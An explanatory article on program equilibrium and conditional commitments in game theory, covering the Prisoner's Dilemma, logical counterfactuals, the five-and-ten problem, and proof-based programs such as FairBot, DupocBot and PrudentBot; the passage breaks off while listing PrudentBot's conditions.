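# Verifiable logical counterfactuals in multi-agent commitment: what agents must be able to check about how a counterpart would respond

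## Commitments that depend on other commitments

A conditional commitment is a binding policy that makes an agent's action depend on what the other agents have committed to. A shop makes one when it advertises "we will match any competitor's price", as does each party to a contract that takes effect only if both sign. Game theorists study these commitments because they allow self-interested agents to cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they won't. Much of the formal work treats the agents as computer programs, since one program can read another's source code before it acts.

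The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a trade that shows the difficulty. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. They would both be happiest with two caps and unhappiest with none. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or hand it over. Suppose each can promise, "I will hand over my cap if you are committed to handing over yours." Before Bill relies on Rose's promise, he needs to know that it binds her and that his own promise counts as the kind of commitment hers asks for. He also has reason to ask what Rose would have done had he promised nothing. If she would have handed over her cap anyway, Bill does better to keep his own and take hers as well.

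### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the trouble with promises

The trade is a case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. Handing over the cap is "cooperating" and keeping it is "defecting". With the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses, and with Bill's payoff first, the game looks like this:

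| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Bill defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bill does better by defecting whatever Rose does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if she cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if she defects. Rose faces the same comparison, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise both payoffs from 1 to 3. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off.

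If Rose just says she will cooperate, she still earns more by breaking her word, and Bill knows it. A credible commitment removes her option to do otherwise, and Bill can recognise that it has. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960, and gives the example of a player who hands the decision to an agent with an irreversible instruction. In this game, however, an unconditional instruction to cooperate makes matters worse, because it guarantees the other side 4 for defecting. The commitment therefore has to be conditional, and its condition has to be chosen carefully.

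The obvious condition for a commitment is the other player's action, as in "I cooperate if you do." *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) models such promises as functions from the other player's actions to one's own and shows that they can allow more than one outcome or none. If two people each say "I go on vacation if you go, and stay if you stay", both going and both staying are consistent with what they said. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises. Kalai and colleagues give a commercial example in which two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and pledge to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

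Bastianello and Ismail still condition promises on actions, and assign the worst payoff to any pair of promises that does not determine an outcome. Kalai and colleagues make each commitment respond to the other commitment rather than to the resulting action. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. The two advertisements determine each retailer's selling price without circularity.

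### Program games

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) gave this idea a computational form. The base game is an ordinary two-player game with action sets A₁ and A₂ and payoff functions u₁ and u₂. In the program game built on it, player 1 submits a program p₁ from a set P₁, and player 2 submits p₂ from a set P₂. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns an action, so p₁ is a function from P₂ to A₁, and p₂ is a function from P₁ to A₂. The players then receive the base-game payoffs for the actions (p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). Tennenholtz also lets programs return probabilities over actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own program.

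The players choose their programs simultaneously. Only the programs get to read anything, and by then neither player can change course.

Every program must also halt, meaning it returns an action, against every program the other side might submit. Otherwise the payoffs may not exist. If each program begins by running the other, for example, neither ever returns an action. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a programming language without loops. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes the requirement in its definition of an admissible set of programs, which it calls "mutually halting". It also proves that every equilibrium in fixed actions in the base game remains an equilibrium when players submit programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium with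 each other, so program games make cooperation possible but don't rule out mutual defection.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

The simplest program that sustains cooperation compares the other program's text with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. Oesterheld credits this exact-copy program to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Tennenholtz arrived at it again when he defined program equilibrium. The program needs access to its own text for the comparison. If the setting does not supply it, programmers can use a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code.

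Suppose the players may choose between the exact-copy program, a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects. Running each against each, with the row player's payoff first, gives:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Always defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Exact copy** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

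Two exact-copy programs earn 3 each. A player who switches to always-defect drops to 1, and one who switches to always-cooperate drops to 0. No other program would earn more than 1, because the remaining exact-copy program defects against every text except its own. The exact-copy program is also unexploitable in the sense used by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

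In this small table, the exact-copy program does at least as well as always-defect against every opponent. Kalai and colleagues find the same in a divorce dispute where each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. This result depends on having so few options. If we add a program that cooperates only with always-defect, always-defect earns 4 against it, while the exact-copy program earns 1.

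The equilibrium is also very fragile. If one player's copy contains an extra space, a renamed variable or a comment, the texts no longer match. Both programs then defect and both players get 1, although the programs follow the same rule and both players wanted to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this could easily happen between programs from different communities. One could add a list of approved texts to the program, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody must then decide in advance who belongs on it and check that everyone on it would cooperate in return. Programs that prove facts about each other or simulate each other don't need such a list.

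### How much commitments can sustain

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one instance of a much broader result. A player's minimax value is the best payoff the player can still get when everyone else plays so as to hold that payoff down:

vᵢ = min (over the others' strategies) max (over i's own actions) of uᵢ

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this value is 1 for each player. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least this value, and feasible if some combination of strategies produces it. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar result about games that the same players play repeatedly.

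His proof extends the exact-copy program. Every player submits the same program text, which contains each player's part in the target outcome and instructions for punishing each possible deviator. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If player *i*'s text differs, the other programs switch to the strategies that hold *i* to vᵢ, so *i* gains nothing by deviating.

The theorem covers lopsided outcomes as well as fair ones. If Bill always cooperates and Rose cooperates with probability one half, Bill averages 1.5 and Rose 3.5. Both averages exceed 1, so some pair of programs sustains this outcome too. Rose could lower her probability of cooperating to one third, which would give Bill exactly 1 and her 3⅔.

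Tennenholtz's programs randomise independently of each other, which lowers the payoffs players can achieve in some other games. Kalai and colleagues consider a contest in which two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a shared coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise separately, the best symmetric strategy is for each to give way with probability 3/8, which gives each only 3⅛ on average because sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does.

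Kalai and colleagues recover the missing value with general commitment devices. A device can be a lawyer, a contract or anything else that has a definite response to each device the other player might use. Each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a punishing action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to draw from the lottery. If one player chooses their number uniformly at random, the remainder is also uniformly random, so the other player cannot bias the draw. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its punishing action. For every finite two-player game, a single set of such devices supports every individually rational payoff pair that a shared lottery can attain, and players remain free to make no commitment.

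These constructions are general but still fragile. They specify how each device responds to every other device, but not how a real device would recognise which one it faces. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, observe that the constructions avoid circularity by responding to the other device's particular identity. As a result, they punish a different device even if it would have made all the same decisions.

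### The branch that never runs

When two exact-copy programs meet, each cooperates and stops, so its instruction to defect never runs. Two always-cooperate programs, which differ only in lacking that instruction, would produce the same record of play, with 3 for each player. The exact-copy pair is an equilibrium, but the always-cooperate pair is not, because either player could switch to always-defect and collect 4.

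A player needs to know more than that the counterpart will cooperate, because if that cooperation is unconditional, the player has a reason to defect. A self-interested player keeps cooperating because it knows the counterfactual response, meaning what the other side's commitment would have done had the player committed differently. Kalai and colleagues build this knowledge into their notion of equilibrium, in which each player picks the best commitment device given the other device's "known responses" to "hypothetical alternatives".

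The exact-copy program meets this demand with a simple text comparison. Its author knows how it responds to any other text, so if the counterpart's text matches, the author also knows how the counterpart would respond. An agent that faces an unfamiliar program cannot infer its responses this way.

### When commitments clash

In the Prisoner's Dilemma there is one obvious outcome to aim for. Bargaining problems have several, and the parties rank them differently. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use a Scheduling Game as their example. Two people leave it to their AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting, and they meet only if both assistants name the same slot:

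| Result | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants name Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both assistants name Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both assistants name Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The assistants name different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each player's minimax value here is 3/7, so the folk theorem allows a program equilibrium at any of the three meetings, but it doesn't determine which one the players will choose. Suppose player 1 submits Tennenholtz's program with Slot 1 as the target and player 2 submits it with Slot 2. Because the texts differ, each program plays its punishment strategy, and both players average 3/7, less than half of what each would have received even at Slot 3.

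A softer commitment can fail as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a program that demands its owner's favourite slot but gives way to one particular opponent, the program that always names the other slot. Pairing this yielding program with the stubborn one produces the following payoffs:

| | Player 2: always Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 2, but yields to "always Slot 1" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: always Slot 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
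| **Player 1: Slot 1, but yields to "always Slot 2"** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The players meet only when one submits the stubborn program and the other submits the yielding one. Two yielding programs fail to meet because each gives way only to the stubborn program's text, which neither contains. Two stubborn programs also fail to meet, but sensible players can still both submit them. Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will submit one of these two programs. The stubborn program earns 3 against a yielding program, and no alternative can earn more than 1 against either, so the stubborn program is player 1's best choice whenever player 1 thinks the chance of a yielding opponent exceeds one in three. Player 2 may reason the same way, in which case the players fail to meet even though each program is a best response to its owner's beliefs.

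DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore drop the Nash equilibrium requirement that players' expectations about each other be correct. Meeting in Slot 3 would be a Pareto improvement on not meeting. To reach that outcome, they look for a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

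## Three meanings of "how the other would have responded"

"How the other would have responded" to a different commitment can mean at least three things, and agents need different evidence to check each one.

Suppose Bill and Rose submit programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for a lone defector, whose counterpart gets 0. Call Bill's program b and Rose's program r. Her program reads his and returns the action r(b), which happens to be "cooperate". Bill wants to know how Rose would have responded had he committed to defecting. He could be asking about:

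- a different input: what r would have returned if it had read some other program;
- a different program: what Rose would have submitted in place of r;
- a different output: what would follow if r had read b, just as it did, and returned "defect".

### A different input

Let d be the program that always defects. Since r is a function from programs to actions, r(d) has a definite value even if nobody ever submits d. For instance, if r is the exact-copy program, r(d) is "defect", because the text of d doesn't match r's. Bill can check this by reading r or by running it on d. The claim "had Bill submitted d, Rose's program would have defected" is an ordinary counterfactual, like the claim that a calculator would have shown 9 had somebody entered 4 + 5. Bill could have submitted d, and r's code determines what it would have done in response, though this may be hard to work out if r is long, and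 nobody can run r on every program.

### A different program

Rose's program r need not contain her reasons for choosing it. Two versions of Rose could submit the same exact-copy program for different reasons. One would have submitted it whatever she expected of Bill. The other submitted it because she expected him to do the same, and would have submitted always-defect if she had expected d. Bill receives the same text from both, so he cannot tell which one he faces by reading it. He would have to learn about Rose's habits, her incentives or the way she selects programs.

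It also matters whether Bill imagines a change in his own choice or in Rose's expectation of it. If Bill had switched to d at the last moment, Rose would still have submitted r, because players in a program game choose simultaneously, but if she had expected d, she might have submitted something else.

### A different output

Given r and b, r(b) is "cooperate" as a matter of logic. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare supposing otherwise to supposing that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow from such a supposition.

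Decision theorists care about these claims because an agent that runs a fixed algorithm will take only one action but must compare it with others. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Suppose Bill and Rose are such agents. If Bill treats Rose's action as independent of his, defecting earns him 1 more whatever she does, and many decision theorists conclude that he should defect.

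Soares and Fallenstein object that this comparison relies on outcomes in which identical algorithms return different actions, which cannot happen. They propose that Bill instead suppose first that the shared algorithm returns "cooperate", which earns him 3, and then that it returns "defect", which earns him 1. This favours cooperation, but one of the two suppositions must be impossible.

Standard logic doesn't help with impossible suppositions, because it counts "if X, then Y" as false only when X is true and Y is false. Since r(b) is never "defect", "if r(b) is 'defect', Bill gets 4" and "if r(b) is 'defect', Bill gets 1,000" are both true. Probability theory doesn't help either. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent certain it won't take an action gives that action probability 0. The usual formula for conditional probability, P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) /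 P(X), then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that acts on such conditionals can talk itself into the worse of two options. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant present, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The agent A and its environment U are both programs, and A has access to both source codes. U pays out whatever A takes. Before acting, A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

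"if A takes 5, then U pays x; and if A takes 10, then U pays y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If A finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, A takes the $5, even though taking the $10 would pay 10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, then U pays 5; and if A takes 10, then U pays 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A's search turns up a proof with x greater than y, so A takes the $5.
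2. U then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, simply because its "if" clause is false.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. A's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
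6. So P does have a proof. A finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step in it is valid. P is true because A never takes the $10, and A never takes the $10 because it has proved P. Further thought would not correct the mistake. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma could make the same mistake if it proved that cooperation would earn it nothing and therefore defected, when the proof works only because the agent defects.

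The obvious repairs help only in some cases. A could search for proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and take the better action. In this simple environment it would then take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer as the environment becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated environment A may find one before it finds a genuine proof.

Adding uncertainty doesn't guarantee sensible counterfactuals either. An agent might nearly always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then keep turning left just because it expects damaged circuits to make turning right go badly.

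Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the real consequences. This teaches it what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it adopts the action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a candidate for a security job whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. The candidate might get away with a single random theft, but would not get the job if disposed to steal. In conditional commitments, the other side also responds to the policy.

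### Attempts to define logical counterfactuals

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two ways to formalise the idea, both versions of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. One uses a graph in which a single node represents the agent's algorithm, with arrows to everything that depends on its output, including the action of an identical twin. The agent changes the value at that node and traces the effects. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for drawing the graph. Such a method would have to recognise the same algorithm when it is disguised or written in another programming language. It would also have to handle an opponent who matches the agent 80% of the time or relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

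The other version searches for proofs, going through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the available policies. It selects the first policy for which it can prove "if the algorithm selects this policy, this outcome follows". Spurious proofs are harmless when the procedure evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not select some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then have to select either that policy, contradicting the first proof, or another that really does lead to the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof instead makes the rejected action look bad, so the agent has no reason to take it.

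This protection disappears when the procedure evaluates another algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that always selects "Low" when "High", "Med" and "Low" would yield 3, 2 and 1. Because the algorithm never selects "Med", the procedure can prove that selecting "Med" would yield 3, and may rank "Med" as the best choice. Bill is in a similar position because he is asking about Rose's program, not his own.

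The proof-based agent can do badly in bargaining even when its predictions are accurate. In a game that Slepnev described in 2011, a human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict any choice and adapt to it, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

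In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, the agent also asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome. It then supposes a corresponding change in everything that depends on that function's output, such as a twin's action or an accurate prediction, and holds everything else fixed. The answers of two calculators working out the same sum are linked in this way, but their colours are not, even if both happen to be pink.

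Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions their theory's main drawback, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. Mathematicians can explore both possibilities because they don't yet know which one is impossible, so the comparison is less reassuring for an agent that already knows its output.

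Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent ask, "What if I used a different decision function?" This avoids the impossible supposition at first, but it fails if a predictor has already modelled the agent's actual function. The agent would then have to imagine the predictor's model giving a different answer about that same function, which is also impossible. A program game avoids this problem because Rose's program reads whatever Bill submits, so if he replaces b with d, it reads d.

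Soares and Fallenstein left open which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something it does not in fact return, and how that failure would affect other algorithms. They were not sure these questions were meaningful. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory.

The forum post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* holds that these counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. In its example, two players each get 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 hears either that player 1 will choose A or that both players will make the same choice. Both messages are true, and the physical situation is otherwise the same. Player 2 treats player 1's choice as settled after the first message, but as varying with their own after the second. If this view is right, a logical counterfactual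 about Rose partly describes what Bill knows, unlike the value of r(d), which is the same whoever asks. Bill then could not verify the counterfactual by inspecting Rose's program alone.

### What the 2026 agenda asks agents to verify

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research plan, DiGiovanni uses "verifiable logical counterfactuals" to mean how agents' "commitment would have responded to other commitments". This is closest to a question about a different input. The word "logical" fits in the sense that r(d) follows from the code alone. But nobody has to suppose that a fixed program returns something it doesn't, so agents can meet the requirement without a theory of impossible suppositions.

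The agenda raises the question of a different program because an agent might demand more when it expects a safe Pareto improvement to soften any resulting conflict. DiGiovanni therefore considers two conditions on the program an agent chooses as its starting point. Participation independence compares this program with the one the agent would have chosen if its counterpart had refused the improvement. Foreknowledge independence compares it with the one the agent would have chosen if it had expected that refusal.

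When agents choose their programs independently, the choice always passes the participation test, for the same reason that Bill's last-minute switch to d could not have changed Rose's program. It may still fail the foreknowledge test, and we can't tell from the submitted code whether it does.

The automatic result also depends on what counts as independent. If Bill and Rose choose their programs by the same reasoning, a functional decision theorist would say that supposing Bill chose differently means supposing that the shared reasoning had a different result. Rose's choice would then change too, and the problem of impossible suppositions would return.

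### Translucent players

Even when nobody has submitted a program, players may believe that others would respond to a change in their plans. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if their intentions might leak. Their example is two firms deciding whether to sue each other, each worried that its decision will leak from the boardroom.

The same reasoning works for Bill and Rose. Suppose Bill expects Rose to cooperate, but believes that if he switched to defecting, she would find out with probability ε and defect too. Switching would earn him 4(1 − ε) + ε = 4 − 3ε on average. If ε is greater than one third, this is less than the 3 he gets from cooperating.

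Halpern and Pass represent a situation as a state that specifies each player's strategy and beliefs. A "closest-state" function takes a state, a player and an alternative strategy, and returns the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy. A player is rational if, given their beliefs, no switch would give them a higher expected payoff in the resulting states. Ordinary game theory is the special case in which everyone else's strategies and beliefs stay the same.

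Suppose the players know each other's actual strategies and there is common belief in rationality: everyone is rational, everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Halpern and Pass prove that, leaving randomised strategies aside, the possible outcomes are exactly the individually rational ones, meaning those where each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves. In their proof, each player believes that any change of strategy would meet the most damaging response available. That response need not be rational for the player who carries it out.

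A stricter condition does. Under common counterfactual belief of rationality, each player also believes that the others would still be rational if that player switched, and that the others hold the corresponding beliefs in turn. A game from Halpern and Pass, cut down here to three numbers, shows the difference. Both players announce a number and receive the smaller of the two, and whoever announced the larger number gets an extra 0.5:

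| | Rose: 1 | Rose: 2 | Rose: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill: 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |
| **Bill: 2** | 1.5, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2.5 |
| **Bill: 3** | 1.5, 1 | 2.5, 2 | 3, 3 |

Two programs could keep the players at (2, 2) by announcing 2 to a copy and 1 to anything else, since a player who deviated would get at most 1.5. But announcing 1 never earns more than 1, while either other number guarantees at least 1.5. A rational Rose would therefore never announce 1, and the threat would not deter Bill, who knows this. Once 1 is ruled out, announcing 2 earns at most 2 and announcing 3 guarantees at least 2.5, so only (3, 3) remains. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma does meet the stricter condition, because answering defection with defection does not hurt the player who does it.

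Halpern and Pass attribute the contrast with program equilibrium to these self-harming punishments, which programs can carry out but rational players would not. If Rose has submitted a binding program, Bill needs to know only what it returns, however much a punishment would harm her, but if she is still free to choose, he has to consider what she would want to do.

Their theorems show that suitable beliefs exist, but not that those beliefs are correct. Players can know each other's actual strategies and still be wrong about how the others would respond to a change. Bill might cooperate because he thinks Rose would retaliate if he defected, when she would have cooperated anyway. He could check this by reading her program.

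### Worlds that do not occur

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, objects that program equilibrium makes players transparent to each other only in the actual world. The programs can read each other, but nothing ensures that they would have been the same if a player had picked a different strategy. Fourny wants transparency in every possible world and proposes the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, in which players are rational and predict each other correctly whatever they choose.

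In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the reasoning starts from the fact that each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which someone gets 0, leaving mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A player who cooperates can now count on the other doing the same, so cooperating guarantees 3 and rules out mutual defection.

If such an equilibrium exists, it is unique and Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. About 9 million of the 12 million three-by-three games Fourny tried had one.

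The objection has little force against r(d), because the rules of the game let each program read the other, so r would have read d if Bill had submitted it. The objection applies to Rose's choice of r, because the code doesn't determine what she would have submitted if she had expected something else. Fourny fills this gap by assuming correct prediction in all worlds, and leaves open how to adapt program games to match that assumption.

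### Two counterparts who cooperate

Suppose Bill's program b cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it, which it could establish by proof or simulation. Rose submits either a program that cooperates with everyone or one that, like Bill's, cooperates only with cooperators. In both cases Bill and Rose cooperate and get 3 each, but the three readings of Bill's question give different results:

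| Bill's question | Rose's program cooperates with everyone | Rose's program cooperates only with cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| What would r return if it read d? | "Cooperate", so Bill would get 4 | "Defect", so Bill would get 1 |
| What would Rose have submitted had she expected d? | The code doesn't settle it | The code doesn't settle it |
| What follows if r(b) is "defect"? | Anything, by standard logic | Anything, by standard logic |

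Knowing how Rose chooses her programs could even mislead Bill. If she expects b, she has a good reason to submit the program that cooperates with everyone, because no program can earn more than 3 against b. Had she expected d, she would have submitted always-defect. Bill might infer from this that d would earn him only 1, but it would earn him 4, because the program she actually submitted cooperates whatever program it reads. Conversely, a Rose who submits the conditional program out of habit would have submitted it whatever she expected, yet it would still have defected against d.

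A functional decision theorist would apply the impossible supposition to Bill's output instead of Rose's. If b had returned "defect" on reading her program, the program that cooperates with everyone would still have cooperated, giving Bill 4. The conditional program, whose action depends on his, would have defected, giving him 1. Bill gets the same two payoffs by running r on d, without supposing anything impossible.

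## What programs can check by proof and by simulation

Bill can find out how Rose's program r responds to always-defect by running it, because always-defect ignores its input. It is harder to find out how r responds to Bill's own program b, because r's action may depend on a prediction of what b will do, which in turn depends on what r does. Bill's program can handle this circularity by searching for a proof about r's action, or by running r and ending the chain of simulations at random.

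### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, "r returns 'cooperate' on reading b" can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

If Bill submits FairBot as b, it cooperates exactly when it can prove that r(b) is "cooperate", and it checks nothing else about Rose's program. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates when Rose's program defects, so it is unexploitable. Unlike the exact-copy program, it can also cooperate with programs that are worded differently from itself.

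Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This result is less obvious, because Bill's program seems to need a proof that Rose's will prove that Bill's will prove, and so on without end, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, posed a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected defection.

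### Löb's theorem and the circle

Slepnev's proof uses Löb's theorem, which also leads the agent to choose wrongly in the five-and-ten problem. By this theorem, if arithmetic proves "if □P, then P", where □P means "P has a proof", then it also proves P.

Suppose Bill and Rose submit two differently written FairBots. Let A be "Bill's program cooperates" and B be "Rose's program cooperates".

1. Bill's program cooperates if B has a proof, so □B implies A. In the same way, □A implies B. Arithmetic can prove both facts from the code.
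2. Suppose "A and B" has a proof. Then A has a proof and so does B.
3. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. Arithmetic has now proved "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. Each program's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The first three steps show only what would follow if a proof existed. Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, and the argument for the theorem shows how to avoid the endless chain. Let P be "both programs cooperate", and let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ has a proof, then P". Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referential sentences.

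1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic can also prove that Ψ has one. Together these give P, so P has a proof.
2. We already know that if P has a proof, P is true. So if Ψ has a proof, then P.
3. This is exactly what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2, P is true.

One self-referring sentence replaces the infinite chain. The two programs can use different programming languages or axioms, as long as both sets of axioms support this argument.

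Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions might cooperate on the same basis. Suppose each of two organisations has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. Inspectors could document both policies and attach a signed prediction that both organisations will cooperate. The document wouldn't enforce anything, but the two policies would make its prediction come true. Critch and colleagues conjecture that logicians can make this more direct form of the argument rigorous.

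### Searches with a length limit

FairBot is an idealisation, because no real program can search through infinitely many proofs before giving up. Critch and colleagues define DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which searches only proofs of up to k characters. It checks the same fact as FairBot and is unexploitable for the same reason. Critch had already proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). This theorem implies that two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough.

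CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") has the opposite default. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that r(b) is "defect", and cooperates if it finds none. With k = 10, CupodBot cooperates even with always-defect, because no proof is that short. With k = 1 billion, it finds a proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This self-fulfilling argument leads the programs to whichever action they take on finding a proof.

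Critch and colleagues also conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but they could not prove it. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved this for every k, in a proof system they specify exactly, and checked the result with the proof assistant Lean. Their "transposition" argument swaps the two actions:

1. Two symbols in the proof system stand for "cooperate" and "defect", and the axioms treat them alike. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
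2. Swapping the actions throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CupodBot.
3. When the two programs meet, their searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. In both cases the programs take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's owner gets 4 and CupodBot's owner gets 0. CupodBot had DupocBot's complete code and searched for a proof that DupocBot would defect, but no such proof exists within k characters. A program can therefore have its counterpart's full code and still be unable to predict its move within the proof limit.

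### What FairBot leaves unchecked

FairBot and a DupocBot with a large enough k also cooperate with always-cooperate, because its cooperation is easy to prove. Bill then gets 3, when he could have got 4 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault. They imagine a person with a cold who can "cooperate" with the virus by going out and spreading it, while the virus "cooperates" by not making the person sicker. The virus stays mild whatever the person does, and people feel no obligation to repay it by infecting their friends.

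One possible fix is to have the program check an "if–then" statement. Critch and colleagues define CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". In standard logic, this statement is true whenever the opponent cooperates, for whatever reason, so proving it does not show how the opponent would respond to different behaviour. CIMCIC therefore cooperates with always-cooperate too. Duclaux and colleagues find that it takes the same action as DupocBot against all eight programs in their main library.

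A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with always-cooperate, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k it defects against every program. If DIMCID finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement true. By Löb's theorem, this circular reasoning yields an actual proof, which doesn't depend on what the opponent does. DIMCID makes the same mistake as the agent that takes $5 instead of $10.

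### PrudentBot's second check

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues also introduce, checks how the opponent treats somebody else. Let d again be always-defect. If Bill submits PrudentBot as b, it cooperates with r only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that r(b) is "cooperate";
- a slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that r(d) is "defect".

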